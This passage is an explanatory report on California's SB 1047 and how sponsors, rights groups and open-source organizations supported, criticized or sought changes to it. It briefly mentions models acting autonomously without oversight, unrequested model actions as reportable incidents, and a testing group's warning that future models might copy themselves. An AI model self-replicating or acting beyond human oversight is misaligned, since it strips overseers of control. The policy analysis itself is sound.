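# How civil-society groups divided over California's SB 1047

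## What was SB 1047, and how do groups take sides on a California bill?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It would have required companies that build frontier models, the most capable and costly AI models of their time, to guard against catastrophes such as an attack with an engineered virus or a crippled power grid. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Scott Kohler wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that no other state measure on AI had stirred as much controversy.

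Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risks from AI; Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group; and Encode Justice, a youth group. Business associations opposed it from the start. Other civil-society groups backed it, asked for changes, criticized it or stayed silent, and much of this variation stemmed from what the bill did and didn't cover.

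### What developers would have had to do

The duties applied to anyone who developed a "covered model." The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that went to the governor, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic) costing more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds. The dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation, and otherwise only the legislature could have changed them.

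No model on the market at the time met these thresholds. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. Encode Justice made the same point in its letter of support to reassure smaller companies that the bill would not affect them. But because no existing model qualified, critics could also say that the bill regulated something hypothetical.

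SB 1047 required developers to guard against "critical harm," which it defined narrowly. The term covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the model's conduct would be a crime when committed by a person. A final clause added other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model had not materially contributed.

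Before training began, a developer had to put three things in place:

- cybersecurity strong enough to keep outsiders, including sophisticated ones, from stealing or tampering with the model;
- the ability to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant halting the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control;
- a written safety and security protocol, stating how the developer would test for critical harm, which safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down.

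The shutdown rule covered only copies "under the developer's control", so it didn't apply to copies on other people's machines. This mattered to people who work with open models, which anyone can download and alter. The developer also had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

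Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it. After release, an independent auditor had to check compliance every year, starting in 2026, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

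The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. This protection was wider than the rest of the bill, extending to contractors and to unpaid advisers working on critical risks. It also applied to warnings about models below the size threshold, if the employee had reasonable cause to think the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

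SB 1047 also required cloud providers to check on any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The provider had to record the customer's identity, payment method and purpose for renting, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It also had to keep the customer's internet addresses, hold records for seven years and be able to shut off the rented machines.

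The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The penalty for a first violation was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the Attorney General could still seek a court order.

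The last part of the bill was CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and startups some of the computing power that large companies buy for themselves. A 14-member consortium, drawn from a pool that included labor organizations, ethicists and consumer advocates, would have planned it, but only after the legislature funded it in a budget. By contrast, on the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have overseen the safety rules, the bill reserved no seats for labor, civil rights or consumer groups. It reserved seats for the open-source community, the AI industry, academics and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and let the Senate Rules Committee choose two members.

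### A frontier model and a hiring algorithm

SB 1047 would cover a company that trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost just over $100 million. The company would have to write and publish its protocol, test the model for critical harm, hire an auditor and report incidents. If it skipped the safeguards and someone used the model to take down a hospital network, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of about $10 million for a first violation and about $30 million for a second, on top of damages.

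Suppose a software vendor spends $200,000 to train a program that ranks job applicants. Hundreds of employers use it, and it consistently ranks women below equally qualified men. SB 1047 does not cover this program because its training cost is one five-hundredth of the threshold.

The kind of harm matters as well as size. If the vendor rebuilt its program on top of a covered model, that model's developer would have duties for the copies it controlled, but only to prevent critical harm. Biased rankings are not a weapon, a cyberattack or the kind of crime the bill described, which results in death, serious injury or loss of property. Even if the women turned away together lost more than $500 million in wages, that would not qualify, because the dollar threshold applied only to damage from the listed causes. It would also be hard to call the bias a grave harm to "public safety and security."

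The bill left existing discrimination law in force, so the vendor would still have had to follow it. But any new rules for such a program would have had to come from other bills, such as AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), AB 2930 would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' effects every year, and would have required that people be notified when such a tool helped make an important decision about them. Kohler drew the same contrast between SB 1047 and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying that most state laws addressed AI systems' outputs, while SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop them.

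### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the governor's veto reached the Senate on September 29, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The floor votes come from the year-end record of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024), which opposed the bill. The committee votes come from the roll calls on LegiScan's page of the same title (2024).

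| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| May 21 | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly privacy committee approves it with amendments | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly judiciary committee approves it with amendments | 9–1 |
| August 28 | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it | |

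Some sources give slightly different totals. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced a 49–15 Assembly vote on the day it took place, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and a 29–9 final Senate vote in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Members presumably added or switched votes afterward.

The Senate voted twice because the Assembly had changed the text substantially. The spring version exempted a developer from most duties if it certified, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capability. CalChamber called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly privacy committee agreed that the exemption made little sense and removed it in June, so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess the risks.

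Wiener made the best-known changes in August, after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, set them out for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors. Four of them come up again and again in the arguments over the bill:

- Criminal penalties. Before, a senior officer certified compliance under penalty of perjury, which is a crime. After, the officer signed a statement of compliance, and the bill created no new criminal liability.
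- The Frontier Model Division. Before, a new state office would have reviewed certifications, issued guidance and accredited auditors. After, there was no such office. The existing Government Operations Agency took over the compute threshold, the guidance and the rules for auditors, and the board above it grew from five members to nine.
- "Reasonable assurance." Before, developers had to provide reasonable assurance that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After, they had to take "reasonable care," the usual standard in injury lawsuits, which asks what a sensible person would have done in the same position.
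- CalCompute. Before, the state's Department of Technology would have set it up. After, the plan was to house it in the University of California, though the final text asked only for "reasonable efforts" to do so.

The August amendments also limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat, and dropped a requirement Economic Security California Action had argued for in the spring, that cloud companies and frontier developers publish uniform prices. Most of the amendments answered complaints from companies and open-source developers, but some made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, which earlier drafts had only required them to send to the state, and mandatory audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, as the June draft had proposed. No amendment on Calvin's list extended the bill to discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs,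 so groups that wanted protection from those had no more reason to support it in late August than in June.

### How a group registers a position

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it and guides it through the Legislature. A sponsor is an outside organization that proposes or champions the bill and helps the author pass it. This confuses people who follow Congress, where the sponsor is the legislator who introduces the bill.

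Other groups take part by writing to the committees that hear the bill. Before each hearing, committee staff write a public analysis that summarizes the bill, discusses its problems, proposes amendments and quotes letters from both sides. Staff do not have to be neutral. In the 36-page analysis for the June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's demands "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" of the industry. The last pages of each analysis list every organization that has filed a position, known as a registered position.

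That June analysis listed thirty-nine organizations in support of the bill, including its three sponsors, and nineteen in opposition. Two others, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, registered "support if amended," meaning they would support the bill if its author made the changes they asked for. The software trade group BSA and California Life Sciences registered "oppose unless amended," meaning they would drop their opposition if the author made the changes they wanted.

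These lists are the best evidence of who stood where, but they are easy to misread. Every name gets one line, so the lists give White Space Marketing Group the same weight as the state council of the Service Employees International Union. A single letter can also add many names. CalChamber wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, which may be why the opponents include the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for traffic-control companies.

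The lists also change from hearing to hearing. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded 41 supporters and 9 opponents. Those supporters included the Future of Life Institute and a council of ironworkers' unions, which are missing from the June list, while the service employees and the Latino Community Foundation appear on it. A missing name does not necessarily mean that a group changed its mind. A civil rights organization that never filed a letter may have disliked the bill, or may have approved of it but been busy with other work.

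### Safety-focused and harms-focused groups

Much of the argument over SB 1047 was between safety-focused and harms-focused groups. Safety-focused groups are concerned mainly with catastrophic or extinction-level risk from advanced AI. Their best-known text is a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, that called for making the "risk of extinction from AI" a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety quoted the statement when it asked the Senate to vote for SB 1047. Harms-focused groups are concerned mainly with injuries that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of work. The labels describe emphasis, and some groups fit both. People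 can also hold both concerns. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter that listed dangers ranging from the entrenchment of existing inequalities to human extinction. The labels don't predict a group's position on the bill either, since a group focused on wages or workplace surveillance could still support a bill about catastrophes.

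## Why did three unlike organizations sponsor it?

SB 1047's three sponsors supported it for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund worried about catastrophes, Economic Security California Action about corporate power, and Encode Justice about young people's future. All three also thought that a handful of companies were taking large risks with little outside control, and that the companies' promises to be careful were not enough.

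### How the bill began

Wiener published an outline of his proposal, SB 294, in September 2023, before he had sponsors. It was an "intent bill," which California lawmakers sometimes use to collect comments before they write a full text. SB 294, which his office described in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, already contained much of SB 1047. Developers of the most advanced models would have to tell the state which dangers they were testing for and how they would respond to warning signs. They would be liable for damage from foreseeable risks if they had not taken proper precautions. Cloud companies would have to check on their largest customers, and the state would build CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

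How Wiener became interested in the subject is less certain. The New York Times reported that he attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, activists and entrepreneurs discussed the technology. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, quoted that report and added that the author's former girlfriend had explained AI risk to a state senator at his office. The rest of the post's inside account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill.

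Economic Security probably did not bring CalCompute to SB 1047. According to that anonymous account, the group came up with the idea, and "some kind of deal" then joined its wish list to that of the AI safety groups. But CalCompute was already in the September 2023 outline, and Wiener's office said it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Wiener approached the three sponsors after publishing the outline, to get help fleshing it out. Economic Security could have brought him the idea only if they had talked earlier. It is more likely to have brought the price rules for cloud computing and AI models. Wiener's office did not mention those when it described the outline, but they were in the bill by February 2024, and Economic Security was the sponsor that argued for them.

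Other people had shaped the outline too. Wiener's office said it had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. Its founder, Paul Christiano, argued that companies could remove most of the risk with clear policies for spotting and responding to early signs of dangerous capabilities. SB 1047's safety protocols follow the same idea. METR, a testing group that grew out of Christiano's center, later sent its policy director to a hearing to help Wiener with technical questions.

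Federal politics gave Wiener another reason to act. President Biden had ordered developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but a later president could cancel the order. Wiener and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, both told Quach they were worried about what Donald Trump might do (*AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, 2024). Wiener said a state law would be harder to undo.

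### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety is a research nonprofit, best known to the public for its 2023 statement on extinction risk. Its lobbying arm, the Action Fund, had almost no record of its own before SB 1047. Calvin said the Center had created it partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help, and federal tax law limits how much a charity can lobby.

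The Center's money came largely from donors worried about catastrophic risk. Pirate Wires, an online magazine hostile to the bill, reported that the Center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Quach reported that the Center had received millions from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, but this is probably mostly the same money, because Moskovitz is Open Philanthropy's main funder. Neither figure shows how much the Action Fund spent on the bill.

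The Center's letter for the April 2024 hearing, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted at length, followed the extinction statement with more recent warnings. Scientists from the United States and China had called for "red lines" around some kinds of AI development. New AI agents could write code and take hundreds of actions without supervision. METR had said it was "no longer obvious" that models more capable than GPT-4 and Claude would be unable to copy themselves or cause a catastrophe.

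Wiener gave the committee a technical argument for the testing rules. A model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, but its performance on any single task is harder to predict. Tests on the largest models of the time had found warning signs but no capabilities that the bill would have counted as hazardous. Nobody could say in advance whether a model ten times that size could help someone make a biological weapon, so he argued that the developer should have to check before releasing it.

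The Center's staff argued for the bill in public without relying on the risk of extinction. Calvin told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people could support the bill without believing that an AI would wake up and kill everyone. He pointed to more ordinary disasters, such as hackers or foreign states using AI to take down infrastructure. When the Assembly passed the bill in August, Calvin and Hendrycks both gave statements to Senator Scott Wiener's office, and neither statement mentioned extinction.

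### Economic Security California Action

Economic Security California Action belongs to the Economic Security Project, a progressive group known before SB 1047 mainly for promoting guaranteed income. Its interest in AI began with the question of who profits from the technology. In its letter for the April hearing, it argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI company needs. The companies also owned businesses that supplied those markets or bought from them, so they could give their own businesses and partners better prices than an independent startup would get.

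SB 1047 would have required cloud companies and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful price discrimination. Cloud companies could still have offered discounts or free access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

CalCompute addressed the same problem differently, by offering another source of computing power. The Senate committee's staff cited a Washington Post report that Meta planned to acquire 350,000 specialized AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, focused her statement on CalCompute in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Even the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that opposed SB 1047, praised this part of the bill.

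The price rules and CalCompute would have done little to prevent an engineered pandemic, but they gave Economic Security, a group concerned with economic power, a reason to sponsor a bill about catastrophes. They can't be the whole reason, because the group remained a sponsor after Wiener removed the price rules in August, even though CalCompute still depended on money that the Legislature had not provided.

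Olle's later statements help explain why. In Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), she praised CalCompute as a "public option" for AI development and also urged Newsom to sign the bill so that a few Big Tech executives and investors could not decide for everyone else what was safe. On this view, the safety rules themselves limited corporate power by taking some of those decisions away from the companies.

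### Encode Justice

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose. Its first campaign was against Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that scored the risk of releasing a defendant. The group began with a present harm, the risk that software would treat people unfairly, and took up catastrophic risk later. By 2024 it described itself as a movement of a thousand young people on every inhabited continent.

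Encode's letter for the April hearing was the most technical of the three. Encode described the bill's safeguards: testing before release, monitoring after it with a shutdown if necessary, cybersecurity, and limits on dangerous capabilities. It also stressed that leading companies already followed many of these practices.

In public, its leaders talked more about their generation. In an August 2024 CalMatters commentary, *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president of political affairs, wrote that young people would inherit the results of decisions made now and deserved a say in them. Gandhi also warned that AI's harms could fall hardest on vulnerable groups and the young. But Gandhi said the bill was meant to prevent bioweapons, infrastructure failures and damage "on a societal scale," much the same dangers the Center listed.

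Encode distrusted self-regulation, and parts of the bill made safety a legal duty instead, through required protocols, audits and the Attorney General's power to sue. Gandhi pointed out that Google and Meta had made safety promises internationally and were now lobbying against a bill that would hold them to those promises.

Encode's demand that young people have a say is harder to match to a clause in SB 1047. The bill reserved no seat for them on the board that would have overseen its safety rules. CalCompute would have been open to community groups, and the public could have read the companies' safety protocols, but neither would have given young people a vote. Encode mostly argued that elected lawmakers should make these decisions instead of companies.

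Gandhi also argued that most Californians agreed with the sponsors, citing a poll in which 82 percent of voters supported the bill's core provisions. Support depended a good deal on how pollsters described the bill. When supporters and opponents worked out the wording together, 62 percent were in favor and 25 percent against, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### What the sponsors told the Assembly

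Two of the sponsors testified before the Assembly privacy committee on June 18, 2024, where each witness had two minutes. The Center's lobbyist stated only her name and the group's support. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), shows how much the groups' arguments overlapped.

Revanur, then 19, spoke first. She said a few companies were shaping her generation's future without its knowledge or consent, and racing to release more powerful models while the public carried the risk. She argued from history that industry could not be "blindly trusted to self-regulate," especially when safety cut into profits. She then said the bill would set safety standards, clarify developers' duty of care under existing injury law, and create a public computing cluster.

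Ari Kagan, who spoke for Economic Security, argued almost entirely from the risk of catastrophe, though the group's April letter had emphasized cloud monopolies. He said the bill dealt with "an extremely narrow category of risks," such as an AI that could wipe out California's electric grid or cause another pandemic. He said current models did not pose these risks, but the next generation might. He replied to opponents who wanted to delay that the state should not wait for an AI Chernobyl.

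Kagan also made a different economic argument from the one in the letter. Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised at a summit in Seoul a month earlier to take safety measures similar to those in the bill. If such promises stayed voluntary, he said, a company that kept them would fall behind competitors that didn't. A law would put everyone under the same rules. Kagan had founded a startup that used AI to build donation software for nonprofits, which made it harder to portray him as opposed to the technology.

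He did not mention CalCompute or cloud prices. Wiener covered both in his opening remarks, so the speakers may have agreed beforehand on who would say what. If so, they did not divide the arguments by each group's specialty. The table below compares the sponsors' letters and testimony with their statements to the press in 2024.

| Argument | Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Economic Security | Encode Justice |
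|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | April letter | June testimony | August commentary |
| Companies already do or promise this, so make it law | Hendrycks in the press, July | June testimony | June testimony |
| Researchers and startups need better access to AI | February statement | February and August statements | June testimony |
| A few companies have too much power | — | February, April and August | June testimony |
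| Cloud and model prices should be public and uniform | — | April letter | — |
| Young people will live with the results | — | — | February, June and August |

The sponsors shared most of their arguments, including the one about catastrophe. Only the arguments in the last two rows came from a single group. The sponsors differed mainly in what they saw as the underlying problem. The Center worried about what the models might be able to do, while the other two talked more about the companies that controlled them.

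### The stronger measures Wiener left out

Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch" bill, and he kept three tougher measures out of it.

- Licensing would have required developers to get the state's permission before building or releasing a model. Wiener told the June hearing that the bill did not do this. Developers would assess their own models, and the state could act if they did it badly.
- Strict liability would have made a developer pay for harm that its model caused even if it had been careful. SB 294 had promised "strong liability," but only for companies that failed to take appropriate precautions, and the final version of SB 1047 asked for reasonable care.
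- A right to bring private lawsuits would have let injured people sue a developer for breaking the bill's safety rules. SB 1047 left that to the Attorney General, although victims could still have sued under ordinary injury law.

The sponsors did not ask for any of these in the letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, which was less strict than licensing.

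The Future of Life Institute, a safety-focused group that supported the bill without sponsoring it, asked for tougher terms. It wanted the state or certified outsiders to audit developers, arguing that Big Tech companies "should not be grading their own homework." It also wanted Wiener to drop the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and crimes by AI, since a developer could hardly measure damage that precisely in a test. And it warned that if CalCompute relied on private donations, the regulated companies might end up funding and influencing it. Wiener added mandatory outside audits but kept the $500 million figure.

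### Was it an effective altruist project?

The most persistent charge against the sponsors was that SB 1047 came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members regard existential risk from AI as among the world's most urgent problems. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters linked to the movement with "EA just doing EA things."

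There was good evidence of a connection. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the Center, has close ties to the movement, and Quach described the Center as part of it. The April list of 41 supporters included at least ten AI safety research and student groups, such as Redwood Research and MIT AI Alignment. The Alignment Research Center, which Wiener consulted on his first outline, came from the same community.

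Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* took the charge further, claiming that the Center and Hendrycks had drafted the bill "in all but name." Its main evidence was a podcast interview in which Calvin made the weaker claim that the Action Fund gave technical advice, while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions about what went in. Hendrycks clearly knew the text well. He published a detailed defense of it soon after Wiener introduced it, and he testified for it in July. None of this shows which clauses, if any, he wrote. Sponsors of California bills often supply draft language, so it would not have been unusual for the Center to have written much of the bill.

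Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, made the more specific accusation that Hendrycks could profit from SB 1047 because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools. If the bill required developers to test their models and hire auditors, Gray Swan might find more customers. Hendrycks replied that the company did not plan to offer the audits the bill required, which would check whether developers had done what they said they would. Gorrell answered that developers would still need test results to show the auditors, and that Gray Swan's products could provide them.

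This was a fair point about a potential conflict of interest, whatever Hendrycks's motives were. According to Astral Codex Ten, he then gave away about $20 million in AI company equity, evidently his stake in Gray Swan. He was also the safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, the kind of AI developer SB 1047 was meant to regulate.

The sponsors generally replied that the bill should be judged on its contents. Hendrycks described it as a national security measure and said venture capitalists would probably have opposed it whatever was in it. Gandhi told Goldman the sponsors had tried to stick to "super-reasonable issues."

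The charge fits the Center much better than the sponsors as a group. Goldman, Quach and Gorrell did not report who funded Economic Security or Encode Justice, so it is unclear from their articles whether money from the same donors reached those groups. But a project concerned only with extinction would have had little use for rules on cloud prices. When those rules were removed from the bill in August, Economic Security could have withdrawn its support, but it asked Newsom to sign.

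## Which rights and consumer groups backed it, wanted changes or stayed out?

Few rights and consumer groups took part in the early debate over SB 1047. By the June 2024 hearing, two community or political groups besides the sponsors had registered support, and two digital-rights groups had asked for changes. Over the summer, the National Organization for Women, Consumer Watchdog and ParentsTogether Action backed the bill, Mozilla asked for major revisions, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation moved from conditional support to opposition.

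### Who registered support

The table below sorts the registered supporters by type. The April names come from the Senate Judiciary Committee and the June names from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Neither committee grouped the names, and a few small organizations could go in a different row.

| Type of supporter | April 2 | June 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 21 | 20 |
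| AI safety and AI policy groups | 16 | 13 |
| Economic justice, youth, political and community groups | 3 | 4 |
| Unions | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 39 |

Companies and AI groups made up 37 of the 41 names in April and 33 of the 39 in June. Most of the companies were startups or small investment firms, and some were close to the safety groups. Elicit, for example, which makes an AI research assistant, began inside a nonprofit that worked on AI safety. The Assembly committee quoted a joint letter from a coalition of labs and startups that included the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, so many of the names were probably submitted together.

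The Senate committee wrote that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill. Its list of supporters included many companies but only one labor organization, the ironworkers' council.

The third row includes two of the sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In April, the only other group in that row was Indivisible CA StateStrong, part of a national network of progressive volunteers. The Latino Community Foundation, which funds Latino-led organizations in California, joined in June. The sponsors had won over many AI researchers and investors by then, but hardly any groups that speak for consumers, women or racial minorities.

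Thirty-six names are on both lists. The Future of Life Institute, the ironworkers, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity and the startup Imbue had dropped off by June, and the three new names included Chapman University. At least two of the five had not turned against the bill. A representative of the Future of Life Institute told the June hearing that it supported the bill, according to CalMatters' transcript, and the sponsors still counted Imbue as a supporter in September.

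All nineteen registered opponents in June were businesses or trade bodies, among them the California Land Title Association and two companies that handle insurance claims. But the June list understates civil-society criticism of SB 1047. It omits ALEC Action (2024), the lobbying arm of a conservative group that drafts model laws for states, which had submitted a critical letter with representatives of eight organizations four days before the hearing. It also places the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the bill's most thorough critics, under "support if amended."

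### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's conditions

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a San Francisco nonprofit that defends civil liberties online. In a March 26 letter, EFF (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it would support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it "to focus on the creation of CalCompute." Context Fund, a group that later asked Newsom for a veto, hosts a copy of the letter. EFF was not on the committee's April list, which had no category for conditional support.

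EFF's condition would have removed most of SB 1047. Focusing the bill on CalCompute, a small part of it, would have meant dropping or shrinking the safety rules that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted most. California Life Sciences, which registered "oppose unless amended," told the June hearing that it was discussing an exemption for its industry. Wiener could have granted that exemption and kept the rest of the bill, so the group, though listed as a conditional opponent, was in practice easier to satisfy than EFF, which was listed as a conditional supporter.

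EFF liked CalCompute because it could give researchers and small companies an alternative to a market that only large firms could afford to enter. It wanted the state to pay for the cluster in full and avoid secretive contracts, so CalCompute would not depend on the companies it was supposed to compete with. EFF also said that developers should assess the risks of their systems as standard practice, but it objected to the way SB 1047 turned that practice into law.

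Much of the letter concerned vague wording. The March version of the bill counted a model's "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as a safety incident but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". Its list of catastrophes ended with other threats of comparable severity, and EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, and by what measure. EFF warned that if few people understood how to comply, only the richest companies would be able to operate.

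Wiener and the Assembly dealt with some of these complaints by August:

| EFF's complaint in March | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Developers could face criminal penalties over their safety judgments | No new criminal liability |
| "Sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" had no definition | The phrase was gone, and an incident had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm |
| The category of other comparable harms was open-ended | Kept, with slightly different wording |
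| Cloud companies would have to keep customers' records for seven years | Kept |
| CalCompute should be the focus, with full public funding | Kept as one part of the bill, with no money yet |

EFF had overstated the risk of criminal liability. The March version of the bill made developers certify their safety judgments under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The bill also treated a developer as compliant if it reported a good-faith error within 30 days of completing training and stopped running the model until it met the rules. EFF did not think this was enough, because some problems might take longer to appear.

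EFF also doubted that developers could control what people did with their models. It borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor about phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or file. The email can look like any other office message because the harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. To prevent a model from writing any phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

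The example shows why no developer can prevent all misuse, but SB 1047 required less than that. It covered mass casualties and very large losses, and a request for help making a deadly virus more contagious is easier to recognize than a request for an urgent email about an invoice. Requests that aid cyberattacks are harder to recognize, since an attack on a power company can begin with an ordinary-looking email. The final bill partly allowed for this by excluding harm that the developer's model had not materially contributed to.

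The privacy complaint was closer to EFF's usual work. EFF feared that officials could use the bill's checks on large cloud customers against people using models lawfully, because the bill did not say clearly when the state could demand records or a shutdown. This concern is limited because few customers would have rented enough computing power to trigger the rules, but the amendments never resolved it.

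At the June hearing, EFF's representative spoke during the time set aside for opponents but gave the group's position as "support if amended."

By October EFF no longer described its opposition as conditional. In its review of the legislative session, EFF (2024) wrote that it had opposed SB 1047 and listed the bill's defeat among its victories, along with that of a bill on police use of facial recognition. It still praised CalCompute but said that its early concerns also applied to the final version, including the reliance on "a shaky self-certification mechanism." The criticism of self-certification was only partly fair by then. Developers would still have written their own protocols and run their own tests, but the final bill also required a yearly outside audit.

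In both March and October, EFF also objected that focusing on long-term catastrophes draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, an objection that no amendment to the wording could have answered.

Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, also registered "support if amended" in June. It may have shared EFF's worry about customer records, but taking the same position does not mean it wanted the same changes.

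### Mozilla and the open-source groups

On August 8, a week before Wiener announced his last major amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent him a letter (Mozilla, 2024). Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and is owned by a nonprofit foundation, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that builds open models, and Hugging Face is a company that hosts them. The letter said that the bill needed significant changes to its "fundamental structure," but did not ask lawmakers to reject it. The three groups also praised CalCompute and offered to keep working with Wiener.

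The letter made a civil rights case for open models, which researchers, advocacy groups and regulators can download and test for themselves instead of relying on the developer's claims. SB 1047 left discrimination to other laws, but people worried about biased AI still had a reason to care about it. If the bill led companies to keep their best models closed, outsiders would find it harder to check those models for bias.

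Mozilla and its partners thought the bill would discourage open models by making developers responsible for other people's conduct. They compared a model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will type a ransom note with it. They wanted the law to divide responsibility among developers and users according to what each could do to prevent harm. They also asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance" and a broader definition of open-source AI that would include models released with some legal or technical limits on their use.

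They also worried that startups and universities would soon cross the computing threshold as technology progressed. An earlier letter from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and its coalition, *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, made the opposite complaint. It pointed out that a company might train a model above the threshold and face regulation "in perpetuity," while a rival that trained an equal model more cheaply six months later would face none.

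An example shows which of them was right. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, and prices then fall by 90 percent.

- A startup trains a new model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, for about $10 million. SB 1047 does not cover it, because a model trained from scratch also had to cost more than $100 million. R Street's coalition was right about this case.
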